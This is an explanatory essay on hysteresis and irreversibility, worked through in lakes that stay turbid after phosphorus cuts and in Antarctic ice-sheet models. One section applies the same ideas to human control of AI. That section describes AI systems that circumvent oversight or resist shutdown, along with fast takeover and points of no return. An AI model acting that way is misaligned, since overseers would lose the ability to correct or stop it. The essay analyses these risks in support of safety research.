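# Hysteresis and irreversibility after a threshold is crossed, in lakes, ice sheets and human control of AI

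## What hysteresis is and how a threshold can produce it

A system shows hysteresis when its present state depends on how it got there. The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word in 1881, from a Greek word for lagging behind, to describe magnetic materials. A piece of iron becomes magnetic in a magnetic field and stays magnetic when the field drops back to zero. Removing the magnetism requires heat or a field in the opposite direction. Two pieces of iron with no field around them can therefore differ in magnetism solely because their pasts differ.

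Ecologists use the idea of hysteresis for lakes that stay turbid after pollution has fallen, and glaciologists use it for ice sheets that may not regrow at the temperature at which they shrank. In both fields, the practical worry is that removing the cause may not reverse the effect. Researchers who study advanced AI have a similar worry that if people lost control over AI systems, they might not regain it by weakening the systems or switching them off. Whether the comparison holds depends on a few distinctions, most of which can be introduced with a household thermostat.

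Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 18 °C and off when it passes 22 °C. At 20 °C the heating is on if the room has been warming up from 17 °C and off if it has been cooling down from 23 °C. Julius Garbe, who models the Antarctic ice sheet, uses the same example on the European Geosciences Union's blog and adds that without the gap between the two temperatures, the thermostat would flip back and forth until it broke. The room temperature is the *driver*, the outside condition that rises or falls. The heating is the *state*, the condition that responds. A *threshold*, or tipping point, is the value of the driver at which the system's current state stops being stable. For heating that is on, the threshold is 22 °C. Once the heating has gone off, it stays off until the room cools to 18 °C, the *return threshold*. Between the two temperatures the device has *alternative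 stable states*, meaning two or more lasting states that are possible at the same value of the driver.

A thermostat has two switching temperatures because an engineer designed it that way, but in a lake something other than design must keep it in the same state while the driver changes.

### Self-reinforcing feedback

In natural systems, the usual candidate is a *self-reinforcing feedback*, a process by which a change in the state causes more of the same change. A familiar example is a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* to explain that a change keeps itself going only if one unit of change sent round the loop comes back as at least one further unit. The ratio of what comes back to what went in is the loop gain, g. A small disturbance grows if g is above 1, and dies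 away or settles at a finite size if g is below 1.

Many self-reinforcing feedbacks are too weak to sustain a change on their own. According to figures that Abrams and colleagues cite, 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and the darker water absorbs enough extra sunlight to warm the region by another 0.3 to 0.5 °C. If every later round is as strong as the first, each addition is smaller than the last and the total warming levels off between 1.4 and 2 °C. The feedback amplifies the warming but does not sustain it, so reversing the original degree would reverse all of it. It is usually easy to show that a self-reinforcing feedback exists, but whether the change can sustain itself depends on how strong the feedback is relative to whatever opposes it.

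### The loop worked through

A single equation is enough to show how such a feedback produces two thresholds:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state, r is the driver, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. The term x is the self-reinforcing feedback, which makes x rise faster the higher it is. The term −x³ opposes this feedback. It is negligible near zero (its size is 0.001 at x = 0.1) but outweighs the other terms far from zero. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues, 2021) uses exactly this form for a single system that can tip.

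The system is at rest wherever dx/dt equals zero. With r = 0, that happens at x = −1, x = 0 and x = +1. If x is moved from +1 to 0.9, dx/dt becomes 0.9 − 0.729, or about +0.17, so x rises back to +1. If x is moved to 1.1, dx/dt is about −0.23, so x falls back. The state at +1 is therefore stable, and by symmetry so is the one at −1. If x is moved from 0 to 0.1, however, dx/dt is +0.099, and x keeps rising until it reaches +1. A push to −0.1 sends it to −1 instead. The system could sit at the middle state, as a ball can sit on the top of a hill, but no real system stays there. A system that starts above the middle state ends in the high state, and one that starts below it ends in the low state.

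Setting dx/dt to zero and solving for the driver gives r = x³ − x, which determines the thresholds. If the system starts in the low state with r well below zero and r increases slowly, the resting value of x rises gradually until it reaches −1/√3, about −0.577. There the curve x³ − x has a local peak of 2/(3√3), about 0.385. Above r = 0.385 the low state does not exist, and x runs up to the only remaining resting value, about 1.15.

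When r is lowered again, x does not jump back down at r = 0.385, because the high state still exists and is still stable. By r = 0, x has slid only to 1. At r = −0.385 the high state vanishes and x drops to about −1.15.

| Driver r | State x while r rises | Unstable middle state | State x while r falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | none | −1.19 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
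| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | none | 1.19 |

The middle column shows why the jump comes when it does. As r rises, the low state and the divide move toward each other. They are 1.00 apart at r = 0 and 0.45 apart at r = 0.3, and at r = 0.385 they meet and both disappear. The low state therefore becomes easier to leave long before the threshold. A disturbance of half a unit would have no lasting effect at r = 0 but would tip the system permanently at r = 0.3. Abrams and colleagues call this noise-induced tipping. They also describe tipping in which the driver never crosses the threshold but changes too fast for the state to keep up.

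Just past the threshold, by contrast, the system is slow to leave its old state. At r = 0.395, it passes x = −0.577 at a speed of only 0.01. This slowness is why a brief crossing of a threshold need not end in a shift.

*Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) treats the cubic equation as a minimal model for ecosystems with alternative stable states, and as a way to picture ice sheets and ocean circulation. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) uses it as a qualitative description of algae in shallow lakes and of the thickness of the Greenland ice. The threshold of 0.385 depends on the choice of units and coefficients; in *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (2025), which uses other coefficients, it is about 0.19. The equation therefore gives only the shape of the loop for a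 real system, and only if that system has one. Showing that a particular lake does requires a model of that lake, with phosphorus in place of r.

### A sharp threshold without hysteresis

A sudden change is not always hard to reverse. The same equation shows this if the feedback has an adjustable strength µ, so that dx/dt = r + µx − x³. Course notes from the University of Warwick derive the thresholds for this version, which lie at r = ±(2µ/3)√(µ/3). With µ = 1, the thresholds are at ±0.385, as before, and the gap between threshold and return threshold is 0.77. The gap shrinks to below 0.1 with µ = 0.25 and disappears with µ = 0.

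When µ = 0, the resting state is the cube root of r. As r moves from −0.001 to +0.001, x moves from −0.1 to +0.1, a change a hundred times larger, and the curve of x against r is vertical at r = 0. The shift would look abrupt to an observer, but there is no hysteresis, because each value of r has only one resting state. If r goes back, x returns along the same curve.

Some physical transitions show hysteresis and others don't. Water can cool below 0 °C before it freezes, but ice melts at 0 °C, so the change can happen at a different temperature in each direction. Abrams and colleagues contrast this with what physicists call second-order transitions, which happen at the same value whichever way the driver is moving. In ecology, *The absence of alternative stable states in vegetation cover of northeastern India* makes a similar distinction between ecosystems that respond gradually, those that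 respond rapidly, and those whose state depends on past conditions.

Direct evidence of hysteresis requires observing the system as the driver falls as well as when it rises. *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* measures hysteresis as the average difference between the system's states at the same driver values on the way up and on the way down. Such records are harder to obtain than records of collapse because someone has to reverse the driver and keep measuring.

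### Four things that can happen when the driver comes back down

Writers use "irreversible" for several different outcomes. Garbe, for example, uses it in a blog post for the EGU to describe an ice sheet that would grow back if the temperature fell to a second, lower tipping point. That is hysteresis, but calling it irreversible leaves no word for a change that no amount of cooling would reverse. There are four cases to distinguish.

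In a *reversible change*, each value of the driver has one stable state, and the state follows the driver with little delay, so returning the driver to its earlier value also brings back the earlier state.

*Slow recovery* also involves only one stable state, but the system takes a long time to reach it. If a system closes 2% of the remaining distance each year after the driver has returned to its old value, more than four-fifths of the damage is still there after ten years, about half after 35 years, and about 5% after 150 years. After ten years, an observer could easily conclude that the system is stuck. A plot of state against driver would also show a loop, but that loop shrinks if the driver changes more slowly, unlike a loop caused by alternative stable states. Slow recovery requires only restoring the driver and waiting, so it is not hysteresis in the strict sense, though the difference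 may not matter in practice to people who have to live through those 150 years.

In true *hysteresis*, the system stays in its new state for as long as the driver remains above the return threshold. *Reflecting on the symmetry of ecosystem tipping points* describes a reversal that happens only after conditions have gone back past the point of the original shift. In the worked example, holding r at 0 does not reverse the shift, however long it lasts, but lowering r to −0.4 does.

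A change is *irreversible* when no reduction of the driver alone can undo it. The same equation can produce irreversible change if r stands for something that cannot be negative, such as the amount of a pollutant entering a lake. In that case r cannot reach the return threshold of −0.385, and cutting the pollutant to zero leaves x at +1. The same loop can therefore count as hysteresis or as irreversible change, depending only on how far the driver can fall. The other common cause of irreversibility is the loss of something the return needs, such as a species that has died out.

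The definition says "alone" because people can sometimes change the state directly. At r = 0, if something pushes x from +1 to just below the divide at zero, the system will then move to −1 by itself. Lake managers do something like this when they dig out sediment, as do repair crews when they restart a failed power grid. For this reason, Abrams and colleagues prefer the word "persistence", which they treat as a matter of degree. Extinctions are effectively irreversible. Reversing the lock-in of urban infrastructure is hard in practice and usually takes decades. Users who have moved to a new messaging platform can move back fairly quickly if they coordinate.

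### When nobody can lower the driver

The explanation so far assumes that someone outside the system sets the driver. This is reasonable for a lake, because the clarity of the water doesn't affect how much fertiliser farmers spread. The assumption is doubtful when the state is human control of AI, because that control includes the ability to turn the driver down.

Reversal can therefore fail in two ways. People may reduce the driver and find that the state stays where it is, which is the failure the loop describes, or they may no longer be able to reduce the driver. The squealing loudspeaker goes quiet once someone turns the volume down far enough, but if the amplifier is behind a locked door, the noise continues for a reason unrelated to hysteresis. We can infer little about one failure from evidence about the other. Even if it were proven that people would regain control as soon as AI was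 withdrawn, withdrawal might have become impossible. A guaranteed off switch would also be insufficient if nothing worked after somebody pressed it.

With the locked door, there can also be a *point of no return*, the time after which people no longer have enough influence to change the outcome. It can pass before anything visible has happened. In the equation, r would depend on x and would no longer be a number that somebody chooses.

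### Loss of control over AI, and what the driver and the state would be

*Loss of control* here means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems on matters of consequence. This definition leaves open whether they could regain that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, whereas the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note this disagreement in their review of definitions and propose grading cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their "bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and their "strict" loss of control is permanent. Grading is the better approach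 for studying reversal, because whether control can be regained should be decided by evidence and not by definition.

People could lose control of AI in two ways. In *active* loss of control, the AI undermines human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that circumvent or oppose human oversight, and argues that a system which resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising control. They hand over important decisions because competitors do so, or because they trust the results, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Loss of control can also vary in speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues,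 2025) distinguishes a quick and overt takeover from threats that accumulate over years. An AI that resists shutdown undermines people's ability to lower the driver. Dependence can threaten the return of the state, but it can also prevent people from lowering the driver, because they may be unable to switch off something they depend on. The two forms of loss of control therefore do not correspond exactly to the two failures of reversal.

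In the case of AI, the driver may involve more than the capability of the systems in use. For control to be lost, the *International AI Safety Report* requires capability, a tendency to use it harmfully and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. Stix and colleagues set capability aside because too little is known about its role, and concentrate on where a system operates, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. Natural systems often have several drivers as well. A commonly quoted threshold for the Amazon rainforest is 40% deforestation, but Abrams and colleagues note that, depending on temperature, rainfall and fire, the forest might survive 50% or collapse at 20%. If AI is similar, there is no single level of capability at which control is lost, and a less capable system with wide permissions over a power grid could be nearer the threshold than a more capable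 one with none. There would also be more than one way to lower the driver. *Scaling back* covers both using weaker systems and giving existing ones less authority, while *withdrawal* means taking AI out of use altogether, in one task or in all.

The driver, AI use, cannot fall below zero, the point at which AI has been withdrawn from all tasks. If the return threshold is above zero, reducing AI use far enough would restore human control, but if it is below zero, even complete withdrawal would not do so without further work on the state itself. The curve does not show which case applies, and there is not yet an agreed scale for locating either threshold.

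The choice of state matters even more. If the state is people's control over the AI systems themselves, complete withdrawal restores it trivially, because no systems remain to be out of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Its example is a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and stays hungry. On this definition, a hospital that has switched off its AI but no longer has staff who can diagnose without it has not regained control. Chin and colleagues also argue that control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody at some level. A company might recover control of its own operations while the public recovers none over the company, so two people could correctly give opposite answers about whether the same withdrawal had worked.

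## Lakes that stay turbid after phosphorus is cut

Phosphorus enters lakes in sewage, industrial waste and runoff from fertilised fields. In most lakes, the supply of phosphorus limits how much algae can grow, so a larger supply turns clear water green. This over-enrichment, or *eutrophication*, also causes blooms of toxic cyanobacteria, and fish suffocate when decaying algae use up the oxygen. Phosphorus input is the driver, and water clarity is the state.

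Lakes are good places to look for hysteresis because there are many similar ones and people have cut the phosphorus input to hundreds of them. In *Regime Shifts in Lakes*, the limnologist Stephen Carpenter (2003) reports both successes and failures among these projects. Many lakes stayed turbid after the phosphorus input fell, which either hysteresis or slow recovery could explain. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what keeps a lake turbid, and they need a record long enough to show whether waiting would have been enough.

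### What keeps a shallow lake clear or turbid

In a clear shallow lake, light reaches the bed and rooted plants can cover most of it. The plants keep waves from stirring up the sediment and take up nutrients algae would otherwise use. They also shelter zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae, from fish. All of this keeps the water clear, which lets in the light the plants need. According to Scheffer's *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (2001), these effects buffer the lake against extra nutrients until the load becomes too high. The lake can therefore look healthy while its phosphorus input climbs.

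Once algae shade out the plants, waves stir up the bare mud, and so do bream and other fish that dig in it for food. Fish also eat the zooplankton, which no longer have plants to hide among, so the algae go largely ungrazed. The murky water then keeps new plants from taking root. Stirred-up mud blocks light whether or not phosphorus is still entering the lake, so cutting phosphorus may leave the water almost as dark as before.

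*Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* simulates a whole lake ecosystem. In the simulation, a clear lake stays clear until the phosphorus input reaches 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day, but a turbid lake stays turbid until the input falls to 1.3. If a lake had just crossed the upper threshold, the input would have to be cut by about 65% to make the water clear again. Between the two values, a disturbance can switch the lake from one state to the other. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* describes how cutting waterweed can tip a clear lake into the turbid state.

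The size of the gap depends on the lake, and depth alone can determine whether turbidity responds smoothly, abruptly or with hysteresis (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003). In simulations, the gap also depends on how the modeller represents depth. Many simulations give the whole lake one uniform depth, so plants everywhere run out of light at the same moment. In *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model*, Andersen, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) divided Lake Hinge in Denmark into 16 layers, each with its own patch of sediment, so plants could return to the shallow margins first. The simulated lake recovered more gradually as phosphorus fell, although some hysteresis remained. Simple models probably exaggerate how sharp the shift is, and a study of 902 lakes found no alternative stable states. There is little doubt that the feedbacks exist, but as with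 Arctic sea ice, this doesn't show that they are strong enough to keep a lake turbid after phosphorus is cut.

### How deeper lakes recycle their phosphorus

Deep lakes, where plants cannot cover the bed, can have a chemical feedback. In summer, a warm surface layer floats on colder water and the two hardly mix, so the deep water gets no new oxygen from the air. Dead algae sink into it and decay, which uses up the oxygen already there. Iron in the sediment binds phosphorus in an insoluble form while some oxygen remains, but when the oxygen is gone, the iron dissolves and releases the phosphorus. Turbulence carries the phosphorus up to the surface layer, where it feeds more algae, which also die and sink.

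The amount of phosphorus that returns to the water each year follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero in a clean lake, whose deep water keeps its oxygen all summer, rises steeply once the oxygen starts to run out, and levels off when the deep water has none for the whole season. The mechanism needs enough iron to bind the phosphorus in the first place. It is weaker where the bottom layer is thick and cold, because a thick layer has more oxygen to use up and decay is slower in the cold. Lake Washington, a deep lake near Seattle, cleared within years after its sewage was diverted.

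### The lake model and its three classes

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change*, sorted lakes into reversible, hysteretic and irreversible ones by how they respond to a reduction in phosphorus input alone. They derived all three classes from one equation, which economists have since used widely. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write it as

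dP/dt = L − sP + rP²/(P² + m²)

P is the phosphorus in the algae and L is the input from outside. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate s, through outflow and sinking. The last term is the S-shaped recycling from the sediment, with a maximum of r and half that maximum at P = m. Measuring phosphorus in units of m and rescaling time reduces four constants to two:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x = P/m is the scaled phosphorus level, a = L/r is the scaled input and b = sm/r is the scaled loss rate. The value of b rises if the lake loses phosphorus faster or if the sediment releases less.

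The lake is at equilibrium when a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). As in the cubic equation, the thresholds are the turning points of this curve, where b = 2x/(1 + x²)². The right-hand side is at most 3√3/8, or about 0.65. If b is above 0.65, the curve has no turning points, each input has one equilibrium level of phosphorus, and the lake is reversible. If b is below 0.65, there are two thresholds. The lower one, where the lake clears, falls as b falls and reaches zero when b is 0.5. When b is below 0.5, clearing the lake would require a negative input, which is impossible.

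| Loss rate b | Turns turbid above a = | Clears below a = | Cut needed from the upper threshold | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no jump | no jump | none | reversible |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% | hysteretic |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% | hysteretic |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | −0.053 | impossible | irreversible by input cuts alone |

With b = 0.52, a clear lake with an input of 0.05 has a phosphorus level x of 0.13. If the input rises to 0.07, x rises to 0.24. At an input of 0.0735, x reaches 0.31 and the clear state disappears. Recycling then outpaces losses until x reaches 1.44. If the lake's managers now restore the old input of 0.05, x falls only to 1.31, ten times its earlier level at that input. At 0.03 it is still 1.16. The turbid state disappears only when the input drops below 0.0196, and x then falls from 0.96 to 0.04.

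The table also shows how sensitive the required cut is to b. Lowering b by 13%, from 0.60 to 0.52, raises the required cut from 12% to 73%. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of the constants vary considerably from lake to lake. Predicting whether a particular lake would recover after a moderate cut therefore requires knowing b more precisely than is usually possible.

The equation also treats the sediment as a phosphorus store that never runs out, but in a real lake decades of low input may drain it. Then r falls, b rises, and a lake whose turbidity seemed irreversible could clear with no further action. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), a survey of this literature, describes a later version by Carpenter that tracks the phosphorus in soil, water and sediment separately. That version can still have two stable states after the sediment has had time to adjust, so the hysteresis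 doesn't depend on holding the sediment fixed. A lake that is still turbid a decade after a cut may therefore be on its way to clearing as its sediment drains, or it may be in a stable turbid state.

### Lake Veluwe, with a threshold in each direction

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands comes closest to a measured hysteresis loop. It covers about 30 square kilometres and is 1.5 metres deep on average. Engineers created it in 1957, and for its first decade it was clear, with meadows of stoneworts, large algae that grow on the bed like plants. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) used more than 30 years of monitoring to show that the stoneworts disappeared at the end of the 1960s, when the water contained more than 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, and returned around 1990, when it contained less than 0.10.

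In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus load from over 3 grams per square metre per year to about 1, and began to flush the lake with cleaner water in winter. Phosphorus and algae both dropped promptly to about a quarter of their peak levels, but the water did not clear. Algae had blocked much of the light before 1979, but afterwards the water was turbid mostly because wind and bream kept mud in suspension. The sediment's phosphorus mattered little here, so the mud feedback can keep water turbid without the chemical one. The reduced load, about 2.7 milligrams per square metre per day, lies inside the range of 1.3 to 3.7 where the simulation described earlier has two stable states. That simulation was not of Veluwe, so the agreement is only suggestive.

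The lake recovered in stages. A run of severe winters in the mid-1980s set back *Planktothrix*, a cyanobacterium that tolerates shade and casts heavy shade itself. Stoneworts then recolonised the shallowest areas, and for some years the water was clear above them and turbid elsewhere. Between 1993 and 1998, commercial fishing reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Stoneworts spread into deeper areas, zebra mussels returned and filtered the water, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear.

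This is good evidence of hysteresis, with some reservations. Ibelings and colleagues reconstructed the plant cover of the early and mid-1960s from counts of the birds that eat stoneworts, and estimated the phosphorus level for 1967 from another measurement. Direct measurements also support the upper threshold, because in 1969 they found many stoneworts still growing at over 0.20 milligrams. It is harder to rule out that slow responses widened the gap between the thresholds. The plants of 1969 may already have been dying, and those of the 1980s needed time to build up a stock of spores and other propagules. The neighbouring patches of clear and turbid water are evidence for two stable states, but they were at different depths. Ibelings and colleagues say that field data alone cannot prove the cause. It is also unknown whether the deeper parts would have cleared without the removal of bream,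 so 0.10 is better read as the level at which recovery could begin than as a return threshold for the whole lake.

### Shagawa Lake and Lake Mendota

Shagawa Lake in Minnesota took in sewage from the town of Ely from the late 1800s. In 1973 a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering from outside by 80%. Meyers, in *Lake eutrophication, Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, USA*, records that the lake had not recovered by 1981 because of phosphorus from its sediment. According to Carpenter's *Regime Shifts in Lakes*, standard models had predicted that the annual average phosphorus in the water would fall from 51 to 12 milligrams per cubic metre, but it fell only to 29. In summer, when the bottom water lost its oxygen, phosphorus stayed as high as before and severe algal blooms continued. The lake had still not recovered by 1991.

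By then the water in the lake had been replaced 24 times over, so leftover phosphorus in the water cannot explain the delay. Phosphorus from the sediment can, whether or not the lake is hysteretic. A hysteretic lake could stay turbid after an 80% cut. With b = 0.52, for example, such a cut clears the lake only if the earlier input was below about 0.098, a third above the level at which the lake turned turbid. Sediment that was slowly running out of phosphorus would also produce the same 18 years of blooms, and other lakes with delayed responses did eventually improve that way. Nobody lowered Shagawa's input further to see whether the lake would clear, so the record shows a long delay and a working feedback but does not establish hysteresis.

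Lake Mendota in Wisconsin has a different problem, the phosphorus stored in the soil around it. Nearly 80% of its watershed is farmland, and decades of fertiliser and manure have left far more phosphorus there than has so far washed into the lake. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) describes Carpenter's modelling that year, which found that recovery could take centuries and perhaps a thousand years. UW–Madison also described earlier work by Carpenter's student Bennett, who calculated that the soil would need more than 260 years to return to its 1974 phosphorus level even if all over-fertilising stopped immediately.

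That is mainly slow recovery. Farmers can stop adding phosphorus to the soil, but the soil goes on supplying it to the lake, so the amount reaching the water hardly falls. This can happen without a second stable state. The long forecasts come from models, since nobody has observed such a recovery. Carpenter also warned that the lake could still cross a threshold into a far worse state, even if people stopped adding phosphorus the next day. Paul Hanson's team later used four decades of data to simulate very large phosphorus cuts in the same lake. The UW-Madison Center for Limnology's *Researchers Identify Five “Phases of Recovery” for a Nutrient Polluted Lake* quotes his view that resistance to improvement can be a step toward recovery, which is a reason not to read too much into an early lack of response.

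### Restoring a lake by a second intervention

When cutting phosphorus is not enough, managers can push the lake out of its turbid state or weaken the feedback that keeps it there.

Removing fish is the usual way to return a shallow lake to clear water. With fewer fish, less mud rises from the bed and more zooplankton survive to graze on the algae. If the water stays clear long enough for plants to establish, the plants can keep it clear, and the fish may then recover without making the lake turbid again. Scheffer reports that a temporary reduction of the fish stock can often achieve this. It works only if the lake can stay clear at its current phosphorus input, so fish are removed in addition to cutting phosphorus. Carpenter's book cites a review of case studies, which found that the results may not last unless nutrients are also reduced. The removal also has to be fast and massive, which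 is difficult in a large lake.

In the equation, removing enough phosphorus from the water at once can restore even an irreversible lake. With b = 0.45 and no phosphorus input, the turbid lake stays at x = 1.60 indefinitely, but the boundary between the two states is at x = 0.63. If a single intervention removed a little over 60% of the phosphorus in the water, losses would exceed recycling and x would fall to zero on its own. Mäler and colleagues write that only a change in b can restore such a lake. That seems too strong, since their own equation allows recovery without one, though removing so much phosphorus from a real lake at once may be impractical.

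Treating the sediment weakens the feedback by lowering r, the maximum rate of recycling. Dredging removes the phosphorus, aluminium sulphate binds it, and pumping oxygen into the deep water keeps it attached to iron. In the lake with b = 0.45, a treatment that lowered r by a fifth would raise b to 0.56 and move the lake from the irreversible class to the hysteretic one. In the original units of input, the return threshold would rise from −0.053 to 0.047, only 13% below the 0.054 at which the lake first turned turbid. A moderate cut in phosphorus could then clear the lake, which it could not have done before the treatment.

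Some lakes that had not responded to cuts in phosphorus input recovered after dredging or aluminium treatment, but others could not be restored. A chapter from the US National Academies Press describes more than 25 methods of lake restoration, which differ widely in cost and effectiveness. Adding chemicals, for example, is affordable only in small and medium-sized lakes.

### Setting a phosphorus target when the threshold is uncertain

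Because restoration is so unreliable, it matters where managers set the phosphorus limit beforehand. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock looked for the phosphorus input that would maximise, over time, the combined value of profits from farming and other activities that release phosphorus and the drinking water, fishing and recreation that a clear lake provides. The best input was usually lower when they allowed for variable weather, delays in carrying out policy or uncertainty about the lake's parameters than when they assumed that managers knew exactly how the lake behaved. Since all of these affect real lakes, they advise setting phosphorus targets below the level recommended by a model that leaves them out.

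In an example from Mäler and colleagues, with b = 0.60 and a high value placed on clean water, the best constant phosphorus input is 0.100 and the lake turns turbid at 0.102. A lasting error of just over 2% would therefore make it turbid. Setting the target slightly too low loses farmers some profit, but setting it slightly too high makes the lake's phosphorus jump, and everyone must then cut back to about 0.090 before the water clears. If two communities share the lake and each chooses its own input, they can settle at a combined 0.211, where neither gains by cutting back alone. They would then have to cut their combined input by 57% to reach the return threshold.

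*Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) notes that uncertainties dominate the calculation even for lakes with decades of good measurements. The closing chapter of Carpenter's book, *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes*, adds that statistical models fitted to past data tend to underestimate the chance of a shift, and warns against using them to conclude that reversal will be easy. This is partly because a lake that has always been clear provides few data on how fast its sediment would release phosphorus in the turbid state. Carpenter's *Ecological Economics of Water Quality* describes a simulated management exercise in which the estimates improved after the lake had shifted to the turbid state. He proposes instead comparing many similar lakes, some of which have already crossed their thresholds,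 so that managers can learn about phosphorus recycling without risking the lake they want to protect.

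## Ice sheets that do not regrow when the warming is reversed

The evidence for hysteresis in ice sheets comes mostly from computer models, which researchers check against traces of earlier warm periods. Ice sheets take centuries to millennia to respond to a change in climate, and measurements of how much ice Antarctica gains and loses go back about 40 years. Nobody has therefore been able to observe an ice sheet through both warming and cooling, as researchers have observed some lakes while the driver rose and fell.

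The driver is temperature, and the state is the amount of ice. Glaciologists usually express that amount as the rise in global sea level it would cause if it melted. The whole Antarctic ice sheet would raise sea level by about 58 metres, with most of that coming from East Antarctica.

### Two feedbacks that keep a retreat going

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock that lies below sea level and gets deeper inland. Near the coast the ice is thin enough to float. The boundary between resting and floating ice is the *grounding line*, and the floating part is an *ice shelf*.

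Suppose warmer seawater melts the ice from below, and the grounding line moves inland from a place where the water is 500 metres deep to one where it is 600. Ice floats once it is thinner than about 1.12 times the depth of the water, so the ice at the grounding line is now about 670 metres thick, up from 560. Thicker ice flows into the sea much faster. If snowfall upstream only just balanced the old outflow, the ice now thins, more of it floats, and the grounding line moves inland into still deeper water. Glaciologists call this the *marine ice sheet instability*. The retreat continues until the grounding line reaches a place where the bed rises inland.

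The other main feedback works at the surface. Air is warmer at lower altitudes, so as the ice surface melts and sinks, it meets warmer air and melts faster. *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which each kilometre of lost height warms the surface by 8.2 °C. Each degree of global warming raises Antarctic air temperatures by 1.8 °C, so losing a kilometre of height warms the surface as much as about 4.6 °C of global warming.

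This *melt-elevation feedback* also makes it hard for the ice to regrow. If two kilometres of ice melt, the rock below eventually rises by a little over half a kilometre because it carries less weight. The bare ground is still about 1.4 kilometres below the old ice surface and about 12 °C warmer, so it melts snow that would have lasted on the old surface.

Several processes oppose these feedbacks. Warmer air carries more moisture, so more snow falls on the interior. An ice shelf that presses against islands or the sides of a bay holds back the ice behind it, and enough of this *buttressing* can keep a grounding line stable even on a bed that deepens inland. The rising bedrock also makes the water at the grounding line shallower. In the preprint *Highlighting processes underlying the stability and hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Swierczek-Jereczek, Alvarez-Solas and colleagues (2026)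 measured the effect of this rise by running their model with and without it. With a bed that could rise, the Wilkes basin in East Antarctica collapsed at 5.9 °C of global warming and added about 6 metres to sea level. With a fixed bed, it collapsed at 5.5 °C and added 13 metres.

Over longer periods the bedrock has the opposite effect and makes the ice sheet less stable. Ice is thickest in the interior and presses the rock down most there, which has created much of the downward slope toward the interior that causes the instability.

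### Warming Antarctica by one degree every 10,000 years

To trace the whole hysteresis loop, Garbe and colleagues simulated an ice sheet that started close to its pre-industrial shape, and raised the global temperature by 0.0001 °C a year until the ice was gone. At that rate, 10 °C of warming takes about 100,000 years. Then they started from bare rock and lowered the temperature at the same rate. They changed the temperature slowly to keep the ice near equilibrium, because an ice sheet that merely lags behind the temperature also produces a loop. Recent warming has been about 200 times faster, so the simulations are not forecasts.

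Even at that pace, the ice lagged behind the temperature. Garbe and colleagues therefore stopped the warming or cooling at each full degree, and at some half degrees, and ran the model at a fixed temperature until the ice volume stopped changing. At 6 °C of warming, the ice volumes in the slow warming and cooling runs differed by the equivalent of more than 35 metres of sea level. In the equilibrium runs, the difference was just over 20 metres. Roughly two-fifths of the larger difference was therefore due to slow recovery, and the rest was hysteresis in the strict sense.

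As the temperature rose, the ice volume at first grew slightly because more snow fell. At around 2 °C above pre-industrial temperature, West Antarctica partly collapsed, mainly because the ocean melted the ice. Between 6 and 9 °C, the ice sheet lost more than 70% of its volume, equivalent to over 40 metres of sea-level rise, mainly through the melt-elevation feedback. Above 10 °C, almost no ice was left. Sea level rose by 1.3 metres per degree of warming below 2 °C, 2.4 metres per degree between 2 and 6 °C, and about 10 metres per degree between 6 and 9 °C.

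The first threshold was hard to detect from how the ice sheet looked. In the slow run, West Antarctica still looked largely intact between 1 and 2 °C of warming, but in the equilibrium runs, large parts of it eventually collapsed at the same warming or less.

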